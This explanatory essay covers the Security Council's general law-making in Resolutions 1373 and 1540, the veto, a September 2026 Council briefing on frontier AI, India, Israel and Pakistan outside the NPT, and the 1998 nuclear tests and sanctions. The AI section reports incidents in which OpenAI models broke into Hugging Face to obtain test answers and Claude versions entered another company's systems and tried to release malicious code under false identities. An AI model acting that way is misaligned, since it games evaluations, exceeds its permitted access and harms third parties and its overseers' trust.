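One objection is that membership is hardly voluntary. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, and a state outside the UN would lose its say in most of the world's diplomacy. Indonesia announced that it was leaving in 1965 and returned the next year. Another objection is that a government that accepted in 1945 that the Council could respond to an invasion did not obviously agree to let the Council rewrite every country's banking laws.

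Council decisions are best understood as resting on consent given in advance, but only within the powers that members granted. Article 25 refers to decisions made "in accordance with the present Charter". A state can therefore be bound by a decision it rejects, because it accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN. That consent gives much less moral support to a decision at the edge of the Council's powers, or to one that a state could not realistically have avoided by staying out of the UN.

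### Two resolutions that made general law

Until 2001, the Council's most ambitious measures, such as setting up war crimes tribunals, each responded to a particular conflict. As Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, Resolution 1373 was different because it created general and abstract duties on terrorism.

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It took much of the text from a 1999 treaty against terrorist financing, which was not yet in force and had been ratified by only four states. The other UN members had to obey many of the treaty's main rules without having joined it.

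The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 at its *4956th meeting* (2004) on 28 April. The resolution was meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and smugglers.

| | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| States must not | Support terrorists or give them safe haven | Help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
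| States must make it illegal to | Finance terrorism, or plan or commit terrorist acts | Make, acquire, transfer or use these weapons as a non-state actor |
| States must also | Freeze terrorists' assets without delay | Secure and account for sensitive materials, and control exports |
| First report due | Within 90 days | Within six months |

Neither resolution named a target country or set an end date for these duties. Resolution 1373 also did not define terrorism, so a government could treat peaceful opponents as terrorists and call its crackdown compliance. The Council still relies on the system the resolution created and met in September 2026 to review the terrorist threat 25 years after the attacks, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported.

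### The objection that the Council was legislating

Resolution 1373 met little resistance so soon after the attacks. Resolution 1540 took longer, and more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak at an open debate on the draft.

In that debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the Philippines said it made no such weapons but would have the same duties as countries that did. "Those who are bound should be heard," its ambassador said. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national parliaments. Algeria said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the international community, but accepted the resolution as an exceptional response to an urgent gap in the law.

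India generally supported the draft but objected that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter did not envisage (Nambiar, 2004, *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*). India would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed, or outside standards on matters for its parliament if those standards conflicted with its constitution or national interests.

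India's argument about unsigned treaties does not exempt it from the resolution, because the duty to obey comes from the Charter, which India signed. India also could not exempt itself as a persistent objector, because that doctrine applies only to customary law. Its complaint about the Council's powers is much stronger, because Article 25 does not require states to obey if the Council exceeded those powers. But no court can routinely review the Council's decisions, so the Council largely judges the extent of its own authority.

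Pakistan was the Council member most uneasy about the draft. American officials wanted a vote before Pakistan took over the Council presidency in May, according to the Arms Control Association. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Pakistan had also recently admitted the father of its nuclear programme was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to Libya and North Korea.

The sponsors revised the draft three times, and Pakistan won several changes. The final text did not oblige states to join treaties and did not apply to past conduct. Pakistan then voted in favour, but declared that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and that it would refuse any inspection of its nuclear facilities. It also argued that fifteen states were not a representative body, and that the Council could never enforce the disarmament duties of its five veto-holding members.

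Both countries soon passed laws of the kind the resolution demanded, Pakistan in 2004 and India in 2005. Each had its own reasons to keep such weapons from terrorists, so the laws do not prove that either accepted the Council's authority. Pakistan also expected the arrangement to be temporary. The resolution set up its monitoring committee for no more than two years, but the Council has kept renewing the committee's mandate, most recently until 2032.

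### Talmon's limits

In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), the lawyer Stefan Talmon accepts that the Council can make general law. He identifies such law by its general and abstract duties, which apply to an indefinite number of cases and usually have no time limit. Article 39 does not require a threat to come from one country or one crisis, so on this view terrorism in general can count as a threat.

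Talmon sees subject matter as the main limit on the Council's power to legislate. The Council may make laws to maintain international peace and security, but not to improve the world in other ways. It could order states to guard their plutonium, but not to adopt a common minimum wage. Its laws must also be proportionate, meaning that they burden states no more than the threat requires. Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007) similarly defends the Council's laws on weapons as covering a narrow field close to its mandate, and adds that the Council is still bound by peremptory norms and the Charter.

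These limits are sensible but fairly weak in practice, because the Council decides what counts as a threat and how much a response requires. A more practical check is that the Council has no police or parliament, so a law that most governments considered illegitimate would go largely unenforced. Talmon expected more such laws after Resolution 1540, and Hou (2023) counts resolutions on migrant smuggling as further examples. In more than twenty years, though, the Council has not used this power to restrict a technology that its permanent members were themselves competing to develop.

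### What the veto does

A Council decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it, but not if one merely abstains. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it orders sanctions. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against itself, as Russia did when it blocked a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

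The veto can protect allies too, and the United States has often used it to protect Israel. It can also protect a permanent member that has lost in court. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States then vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

The permanent members still have to obey the general laws they allow to pass. Resolution 1540 required the United States to control its exports, just as it required Pakistan to. But the United States could have vetoed the resolution, and it could veto sanctions against itself if it later broke the rules. Any permanent member can also prevent repeal, so if 192 members wanted to cancel Resolution 1373 and France did not, the resolution would stay in force.

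Through the veto, the five permanent members kept the right to refuse each new rule, while asking all other states to give it up. Defenders of the veto usually argue that the great powers would not have joined the UN without it, and that enforcing decisions against one of them could start the war the Council exists to prevent. This is a good reason not to order military action against Russia, but a weaker reason to let Russia decide which general laws other countries must follow.

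### The September 2026 meeting on frontier AI

The Security Council held formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France called the meeting while it held the Council's presidency, and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it.

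In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), Barrot said that serious incidents that summer had made the risk grave enough for the Council. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test they were taking. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered another company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. France also argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. This second argument fits the Council's past practice better, because Resolution 1540 already treats the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace.

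The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council, as did Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio called for licensing frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrower agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

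The meeting was a briefing. The Council did not find that frontier AI threatened the peace, order any state to act, or settle whether it should regulate AI. Barrot called the meeting a first step in a regulatory effort that would take time. The United States and China again disagreed about global governance. Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

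In November, governments issued another statement outside the Council, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It refers to a collective responsibility to protect citizens, but such a declaration cannot bind a state the way a Council decision can.

### What a binding AI resolution would need

The Council would first have to find that some kind of AI development or use threatened the peace. The Ebola precedent suggests it could do so without accusing anyone of hostile intent. It would then have to state a duty in binding language and win nine votes without a veto. To stay within Talmon's limits, it would also need to show why a lighter measure, such as compulsory testing, would not be enough.

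Amodei's proposal on biological weapons is the easiest place to start because states must already forbid non-state actors to make these weapons, whatever tools they use. A new resolution could spell out what that requires of companies whose models might help. But *UN Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority. If an AI resolution copied that definition, a government could exempt a company by authorising its work.

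A cap on training, like the one in the 150-state treaty, would be much harder to pass, and the Council's ability to impose it would depend on which states refused it.

| State that refuses the cap | Could the Council impose it? |
|---|---|
| The United States or China | No, if that state uses its veto |
| A close ally of a permanent member | Only if that member does not veto the resolution |
| Any other UN member | Yes, with nine votes and no veto |
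| A state outside the UN | Doubtful, since Article 2(6) may not bind it |

The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which can both veto Council resolutions, so the Council cannot now impose a cap on them against their governments' wishes. If the United States allowed a cap and later broke it, it could still veto any sanctions. The General Assembly could condemn the breach but only recommend a response.

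The Council could still impose the cap on a country such as Brazil if the five permanent members agreed. Brazil would be legally bound because it accepted the Charter, but it could fairly object, as Pakistan did in 2004, that the states making the rule could never be forced to follow it.

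## India, Israel and Pakistan outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 2004, Pakistan complained that the states making a rule would never have to follow it. India had been making the same complaint since the 1960s about the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other party. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and most governments believe that Israel has them too.

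### The bargain and the 1967 cut-off

The treaty divides its parties into five nuclear-weapon states and the non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Articles I and II, in UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, the five may not give their weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and the non-nuclear-weapon states may not make or acquire any. Article III also requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV promises them a share in civilian nuclear technology. Article VI commits every party, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament.

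Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so. France and China joined the treaty only in 1992, but kept their arsenals because they had tested before the 1967 cutoff.

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff for nuclear-weapon states. As Africa Portal (2023) explains, neither India nor Pakistan counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, whatever weapons they have. Either could join only by disarming and letting inspectors verify it, as South Africa did when it dismantled six bombs and joined in 1991. Otherwise, the parties would have to amend the cutoff date. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the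 IAEA's Board of Governors, so China alone could block India's recognition as a nuclear-weapon state.

### Why each state stays out

During the treaty negotiations, India argued that the nuclear powers should stop making weapons at the same time as everyone else gave them up. The final text set no deadline for disarmament, and India abstained when the UN General Assembly commended it in June 1968. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in 1998, called the result "nuclear apartheid". India also had a security reason for staying out, since it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China tested a bomb two years later. In 2009 the Indian government told the Security Council that there was no question of joining the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

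The treaty's text does discriminate, as India charges. It separates states by the date of a test, regardless of how dangerous or responsible they are. The usual defence is that the five nuclear powers would never have joined a treaty that disarmed them at once, and that a world with five such powers was safer than one with twenty-five. Article VI was supposed to end the inequality over time through disarmament. This defence became somewhat weaker in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without setting a date for disarmament.

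Equal treatment cannot be India's only concern, because India has also refused to join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which applies the same prohibition to every party.

Pakistan's position has mostly followed India's. In the 1970s and 1980s it proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia and offered to join the NPT if India did. It was evidently willing to accept the treaty's unequal terms as long as they also bound India. The offer no longer served a purpose once both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and by 2010 Pakistan was saying it would join only as a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

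Israel has never formally admitted to having nuclear weapons, as Dawn notes. Since the 1960s its governments have repeated that Israel will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East, without explaining what "introduce" means. The policy lets Israel deter its enemies without openly challenging them to match it. Israeli officials give two main reasons for staying outside the treaty: regional peace has to come before disarmament, and membership did not stop Iraq or Libya from pursuing weapons in secret. When the 2010 review conference urged Israel to join, its government replied that the conference "has no authority over Israel".

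### North Korea's disputed exit

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so unlike India, Israel and Pakistan, it promised not to build nuclear weapons. Article X lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give all other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and say what those events are.

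On 10 January 2003, after expelling IAEA inspectors, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect "automatically and immediately" the next day. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), North Korea argued that only one day of its three-month notice remained, because it had announced a withdrawal in the 1990s and suspended it on the last day. If a state could count earlier notice in this way, the waiting period would protect nobody. Whether the defective notice took effect three months later anyway is a harder question.

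Governments have never settled whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes it among 191 parties and calls its withdrawal legally contested. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty Heading Toward Its Twilight Years* lists it as outside the treaty, along with India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan.

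Even if North Korea validly withdrew from the NPT, it remains responsible for breaches it committed while it was a party. Since its first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council has also ordered it to abandon its weapons, and that order binds it as a UN member whether or not it is still in the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan, by contrast, never joined the treaty, so they have no past obligations under it to answer for.

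### Whether custom binds the three

A treaty imposes no duties on a non-party without its consent, so India, Israel and Pakistan cannot breach the NPT. Anyone who says their weapons are illegal has to show that customary law contains a matching rule, and it is hard to say what that rule would be.

A customary rule that no state may have nuclear weapons would not fit the practice of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty, which openly keep theirs. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not find a customary ban even on using them. A rule that exempts states that tested before 1967 fits practice better, but negotiators wrote that exemption for one treaty. Under the Court's North Sea judgment, a treaty rule can become custom only if it is of a kind that could form the basis of a general rule of law, and a rule that exempts five states by date is a poor candidate. The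 Court also said in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that a sovereign state's armaments are limited only by rules it has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" leave room for custom, but they do not suggest that a general limit already existed.

The obvious argument for a customary rule is that more than 180 states have renounced nuclear weapons by joining the treaty, including many that could afford them. Germany, Japan and Brazil could realistically have built them, so their restraint is better evidence of such a rule than that of a country with no nuclear industry.

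As with any treaty, though, the parties' compliance does not show that they think non-parties have the same obligations. The near-universal membership that makes the rule look universal also leaves very few non-parties whose conduct could be evidence of a wider obligation. Of the five on the Padova list, four have nuclear weapons or almost certainly do. The fifth, South Sudan, became independent in 2011 and has never been in a position to build them. The practice of non-parties therefore runs almost entirely against the rule.

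The parties' appeals to states outside the treaty also suggest that they do not consider those states already bound by its rules. A 2024 United Nations paper from the preparations for the latest review conference records parties calling on non-parties to accede "without preconditions, as non-nuclear-weapon States". Another United Nations record from those preparations shows that one group of states wanted every party to press Israel harder to join and accept inspections. If these governments thought customary law already forbade Israel's weapons, they would probably say so and demand that Israel give them up.

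If a customary ban on acquiring nuclear weapons existed, India would have an excellent claim to be a persistent objector, because it has publicly opposed this unequal rule since before the treaty opened for signature. Pakistan's claim would be weaker because it once offered to accept the rule if India did. Israel's claim would be awkward because a persistent objector must state its objection clearly, and Israel will not say whether it has nuclear weapons. It could reject the ban without admitting that it has them, but it has mostly rejected the authority of the treaty and its conferences.

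The duty to negotiate disarmament is a more promising candidate for a rule that binds states outside the NPT, since it would apply to every state equally. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice unanimously declared an obligation to pursue such negotiations in good faith and to conclude them, but it did not say plainly whom this binds. According to the Court's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the Court said in 1996 that the obligation "formally concerns" the parties to the NPT, and added that realistic disarmament needs the cooperation of all states. The first remark suggests a treaty duty, but the second could mean either that the duty is general or only that disarmament will not work without the states outside the treaty.

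Every year since 1996, the General Assembly has adopted a resolution that underlines the obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament and calls on all states to fulfil it. India says it is the only state with nuclear weapons to have voted for it consistently. India offered this record as proof of good faith, but the votes are also evidence that it accepts a duty on all states, including India. A customary duty to negotiate lacks supporting practice, because states have voted for comprehensive disarmament talks for three decades without holding them. On balance, the case for a customary duty to negotiate is respectable but unproven, and the case for a customary ban on possession is weak.

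### The Marshall Islands cases

Between 1946 and 1958, the United States repeatedly tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it then administered under UN trusteeship. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, by then an independent country and a party to the NPT, filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine states it said had nuclear weapons. Of the nine, only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six to accept it for these cases, and none did.

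Britain is a party to the NPT, so the Marshall Islands could accuse it of breaching Article VI. It had to rely on customary law against India and Pakistan, which had never signed the treaty. Dawn's report of the rulings described the claim against them as a breach of the treaty, but such a claim would have failed at once. The application against India alleged that it had broken customary duties to negotiate disarmament and end the arms race by enlarging and improving its arsenal, and that it had prevented most other states from carrying out their own part of the obligation. The Marshall Islands asked for an order requiring India to comply within a year, starting negotiations itself if necessary.

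India raised four objections:

- The two countries had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed its case.
- The Court could not decide the matter without the other states that have nuclear weapons.
- Reservations in India's acceptance of jurisdiction excluded the case.
- A judgment would have no practical effect.

India's lawyers also denied that the alleged obligations bound India. They portrayed India as more committed to disarmament than the Marshall Islands, pointing out that the Marshall Islands had opposed the annual disarmament resolution or abstained in nine of the ten votes from 2003 to 2012.

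The International Court of Justice considered only the first objection. It can hear a case only if a dispute already exists, and the judges took this to mean that India must have been aware, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states to do more. In February 2014, its delegate told a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, which India attended, that states with nuclear arsenals "are failing to fulfil their legal obligations". The Court read the first speech as an appeal. It found the second too general to call for an answer, because it did not mention India's conduct and the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons.

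On 5 October 2016 the judges upheld this objection by nine votes to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. They split eight to eight in the case against Britain, and the president's casting vote ended that case too.

The ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017) called the Court's approach "expectedly conservative". It was also rather strained. In court, the applicant argued that India was breaching a duty that bound it, and India denied that the duty existed. The majority ignored this exchange, reasoning that a state should have a chance to respond to a claim before it is taken to court. That is a fair point, but the same judgment said that the applicant did not have to give notice. Judge James Crawford, dissenting, objected that earlier cases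 had not required proof of the respondent's awareness.

The Marshall Islands could have sent India a formal letter of complaint and sued again, but did not. In 2017 Britain stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agree to take part.

The Court therefore did not decide whether custom requires India or Pakistan to negotiate. It also did not rule on India's second objection, which raises a real difficulty because no state can fulfil a duty to negotiate by itself. If the Court had ordered India to open talks and the other eight nuclear-armed states had stayed away, India's compliance would have had no effect.

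### Inspections and export controls

The NPT affects India, Israel and Pakistan indirectly, by restricting what its parties can sell them. Article III(2) forbids parties to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. All three countries are non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. They accept IAEA inspections at particular sites, usually because a supplier insisted. For example, inspectors visit Israel's American-supplied research reactor at Soreq but not the reactor at Dimona, where most experts think Israel made the plutonium for its weapons. Safeguards also cover Pakistan's Chinese-built power reactors but not its weapons plants.

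In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose common export guidelines are not legally binding. From 1992 the guidelines barred most nuclear sales to states that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, except the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. India could then buy very little nuclear fuel or equipment from abroad, and by the mid-2000s its reactors were short of uranium.

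India had broken no treaty, but the nuclear suppliers did not need a breach to justify refusing to sell to it. Their refusal was retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 later required India, Israel and Pakistan to adopt export controls, but it did not restrict their own nuclear weapons.

### The 2008 waiver

In July 2005, the United States and India announced that they would resume civilian nuclear trade. This required an exception to the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to resist. On 6 September 2008, the group's 45 members agreed to let suppliers trade with India's safeguarded civilian facilities, although India kept its nuclear weapons. The waiver cited commitments by India, several of which restated what India was already doing.

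| India's commitment | Was it new? |
|---|---|
| Separate civilian nuclear facilities from military ones | Yes |
| Put the civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards | Largely: the plan covered 14 of 22 power reactors, built or under construction |
| Accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access | Yes |
| Not spread enrichment and reprocessing technology to states without it | No |
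| Continue its moratorium on nuclear tests | No, it dated from 1998 |
| Work towards a treaty ending production of material for weapons | No |
| Bring its export controls into line with the group's | Partly, since India had passed a new law in 2005 |

Critics objected that the waiver rewarded India for refusing to join the treaty. Brazil and South Africa had given up the option of nuclear weapons and opened all their nuclear activities to inspection, and in return they received, among other things, access to civilian technology. India got that access while keeping its arsenal and leaving eight power reactors closed to inspectors. Imported fuel for the civilian reactors could also free India's own scarce uranium for bombs.

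Supporters replied that thirty years of restrictions had not persuaded India to disarm, so the choice was between some inspection and very little. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, backed the deal on roughly these grounds. Supporters added that India, unlike Iraq or North Korea, had never broken a promise under the NPT and had not let its weapons technology spread. India had only used its right to stay out of a treaty, though the phrase "rewarding refusal" makes that sound like wrongdoing.

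The reply is convincing about India's legal position and about inspections. It is less convincing as an answer to the states that kept to the treaty, because India received the same advantage they had while giving up less. The waiver also set no standard that other states outside the treaty could meet. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, partly because of its record on proliferation, but India also had a very large market and Washington wanted India as a counterweight to China. When India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, China insisted that members should belong to the NPT.

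The waiver also weakens the argument from custom. All 45 governments were parties to the NPT, and they would hardly have agreed by consensus to sell reactors and fuel to India if they had believed international law forbade its arsenal.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties meet every five years to review the treaty. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, notes that the parties reached consensus in 2000 even though India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons only two years earlier. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus.

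The immediate obstacle was the wording that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, chose not to put the text to a decision.

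The quarrel exposed an odd result of binding only states that consent. Iran has to answer for undeclared nuclear material and for obstructing inspectors because it is a party to the NPT, while the conference could not accuse Israel, a non-party, of breaching the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026) reported that several states called the attacks contrary to the principles of the NPT and to international law. But the UN Charter, which Israel has accepted, is the law that governs its use of force. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) warns that growing acceptance of force by nuclear-armed states against non-nuclear ones will make non-nuclear states reconsider their own security. Some might conclude that they would be safer outside the treaty with nuclear weapons.

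North Korea gained the most from the drafting. Early versions called on it to give up its weapons, but the final draft omitted that paragraph after Russia objected that "this issue is closed". North Korea's UN ambassador declared during the conference that its status as a nuclear-armed nation would not change. The Security Council's orders still stand, so the omission does not make North Korea's weapons lawful. But it is now harder to argue that states as a whole regard non-proliferation as a rule for everyone, because they could not agree to restate the rule for the one country that had joined the treaty and then built the bomb.

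The review conference also strengthened India's charge that the treaty is discriminatory. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the first draft included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The last draft omitted that principle. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals, though they were divided on almost everything else.

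The treaty's obligations continue without an agreed document, and the next conference is due in 2031. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) argues that failure to agree on one still matters, because a treaty's strength depends on its political authority and its parties' continued support. For India, Israel and Pakistan, this authority matters more than the text, because the treaty has never bound them and the pressure on them has always come from what its members were willing to do together.

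## International pressure on India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests

The NPT's members and the wider UN put their heaviest pressure on India and Pakistan in 1998, when both countries tested nuclear weapons within three weeks of each other. India, which had not tested since 1974, exploded three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May at a desert site near the Pakistani border.

The United States spent the next two weeks trying to dissuade Pakistan from responding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, observers expected Washington to offer to settle a dispute over fighter planes it had never delivered. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May.

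Neither country had broken a treaty. Both had joined the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, but these explosions were underground. Neither had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions. That treaty cannot come into force until 44 named states ratify it, including India and Pakistan, and it is still not in force.

### The wording of resolution 1172

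The Security Council first responded with statements by its president. The second statement, reproduced in Kyodo's *Text of U.N. Security Council resolution on N-tests* (1998), "strongly deplores" Pakistan's tests and describes both countries' testing as contrary to a "de facto moratorium". On 6 June the Council went further by unanimously adopting resolution 1172. The full text, in the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), uses verbs that vary widely in strength.

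| Verb | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Condemns | The tests of 11, 13, 28 and 30 May |
| Demands | That India and Pakistan refrain from further tests |
| Calls upon | Both to stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, not to deploy such weapons, and to stop producing material for them |
| Urges | Both to show restraint, resume talks, and join the NPT and the CTBT "without delay and without conditions" |
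| Encourages | All states to prevent exports that could help either country's weapons programme |

The Council used the word "decides" only once, to keep the matter on its agenda. It imposed no sanctions. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, pointed this out and said the sanctions that individual governments had imposed were unjustified.

### Whether the demand was binding

Only the demand to stop testing could plausibly be binding. In a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that a Security Council resolution may bind UN members even if it does not invoke Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace. Whether a resolution is binding depends on its wording, the debate that led to it and the Charter provisions it relies on.

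The wording partly supports the view that the demand was binding, because "demands" is stronger than "urges" and the Council used it only for testing. The debate offers less support. The American ambassador told India and Pakistan that they should take the steps the Council wanted because their present path made them less secure, which sounds more like advice than an order. The absence of any reference to Chapter VII also counts against the view. The Council mentioned its general responsibility for peace instead, and it called the tests a threat to "global efforts towards nuclear non-proliferation" rather than to peace itself. When it ordered North Korea to give up its weapons in 2006, it invoked Chapter VII and wrote "decides".

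The demand was therefore probably not binding, although a lawyer could reasonably argue that it was. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, didn't treat it as an order. He told parliament on 8 June that the resolution "urges" India not to test, a milder word than the Council had used.

India had objected before the vote. Its ambassador wrote in a letter of 4 June that urging a state to join a treaty without conditions was "tantamount to coercion" and violated the principle of free consent (Acronym Institute, *6 June Security Council Resolution, 8 June Indian Response*, 1998). Pakistan's ambassador said that "Treaty provisions cannot be enforced on non-parties" and that non-proliferation was outside the Council's competence.

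The objection about consent does not invalidate the resolution, because the Council only urged the two states to join the treaties. Any duty to stop testing would have come from the UN Charter, as the duties in Resolution 1540 do. Pakistan's objection that the Council lacked competence is also weak, because India and Pakistan had fought three wars and the risk of a nuclear one was close to the Council's usual work.

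India's complaint about unequal treatment was stronger. In its letter, India asked why the Council had ignored more than 2,000 earlier tests, some as recent as 1996. Costa Rica, one of the resolution's sponsors, conceded that the Council had let them pass "for reasons of global balance". India and Pakistan also complained that the Council had excluded them from its discussions of the draft. This treatment gave both governments a reason to doubt that the Council was applying a general rule, though it does not make the resolution invalid.

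Customary international law might have forbidden the tests even if the Council could not. But China had tested as recently as July 1996, so the pause in testing was less than two years old, and describing it as "de facto" suggests that the law did not require it. By June 1998, 149 states had signed the CTBT. *India and a Customary Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban*, a law article, accepts the argument that those signatories must already refrain from testing, because a state that signs a treaty may not defeat its purpose. That argument does not apply to states that never signed. New Zealand came closest to alleging a breach when it told the Council that the duty to negotiate disarmament applied equally to India and Pakistan, and that their tests were inconsistent with that duty.

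### Sanctions and suspended loans

The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan under the Glenn Amendment, which requires the president to sanction any non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device. The law uses the NPT's definition of a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it classified both countries under a treaty they had rejected.

The amendment had never been used. It ended American aid other than food and humanitarian help, stopped arms sales and government export credit, and barred American banks from lending to the two governments. It also required the United States to oppose most international loans to them.

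Morrow and Carriere (1999) report in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* that the US Export-Import Bank's withdrawal immediately affected about $500 million of planned American exports to India. Direct aid mattered much less, because India was due to receive about $54 million in American development aid that year, and the Congressional Research Service found that two thirds of it was for exempt projects, such as child health. Pakistan had little American aid left to lose, since an earlier nuclear law had cut off most of it in 1990.

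Fourteen countries suspended aid, but only Japan's was large. On 12 June the foreign ministers of the G8, a group of leading industrial countries, condemned the tests and endorsed resolution 1172, according to the Acronym Institute's *India & Pakistan Nuclear Tests* (1998). The G8 also opposed new non-humanitarian loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The United States held less than 18 percent of the votes in those institutions, so it needed allies to block a loan.

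Morrow and Carriere's figures show how differently the two economies were exposed.

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency reserves, April 1998 | $26 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Japanese loans cancelled or suspended | $1.2 billion | $231 million, the 1997–98 total |
| Japanese grants cancelled | $30 million | About $55 million |
| IMF money still to come | None | $1.2 billion |
| Reserves in autumn 1998 | Above the April level by October | $458 million in early November |

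India's foreign exchange reserves covered about six months of imports. The World Bank pays out its project loans over several years, so blocking new ones made little immediate difference. India also raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians abroad. Its stock market fell 27 percent between the tests and the end of the year, compared with 4 percent in the rest of Asia, but Morrow and Carriere attribute most of the fall to the government's economic policy. Sanctions still affected share prices, and Indian shares dropped almost 10 percent relative to other Asian markets just after Washington announced the details on 18 June.

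Pakistan depended on IMF loans, and confidence collapsed when the G8 blocked them. On the open market, the price of a dollar rose from 45 rupees in early May to 63 in mid-July. The government cut its growth forecast for the financial year from 6 percent to 3.1 percent. A $1.5 billion rescue package from Arab lenders stalled because the lenders wanted Pakistan to settle with Washington and the IMF first. Pakistan did some of the damage itself by freezing all foreign currency accounts on the day of its first tests, which stopped Pakistanis abroad from sending money home.

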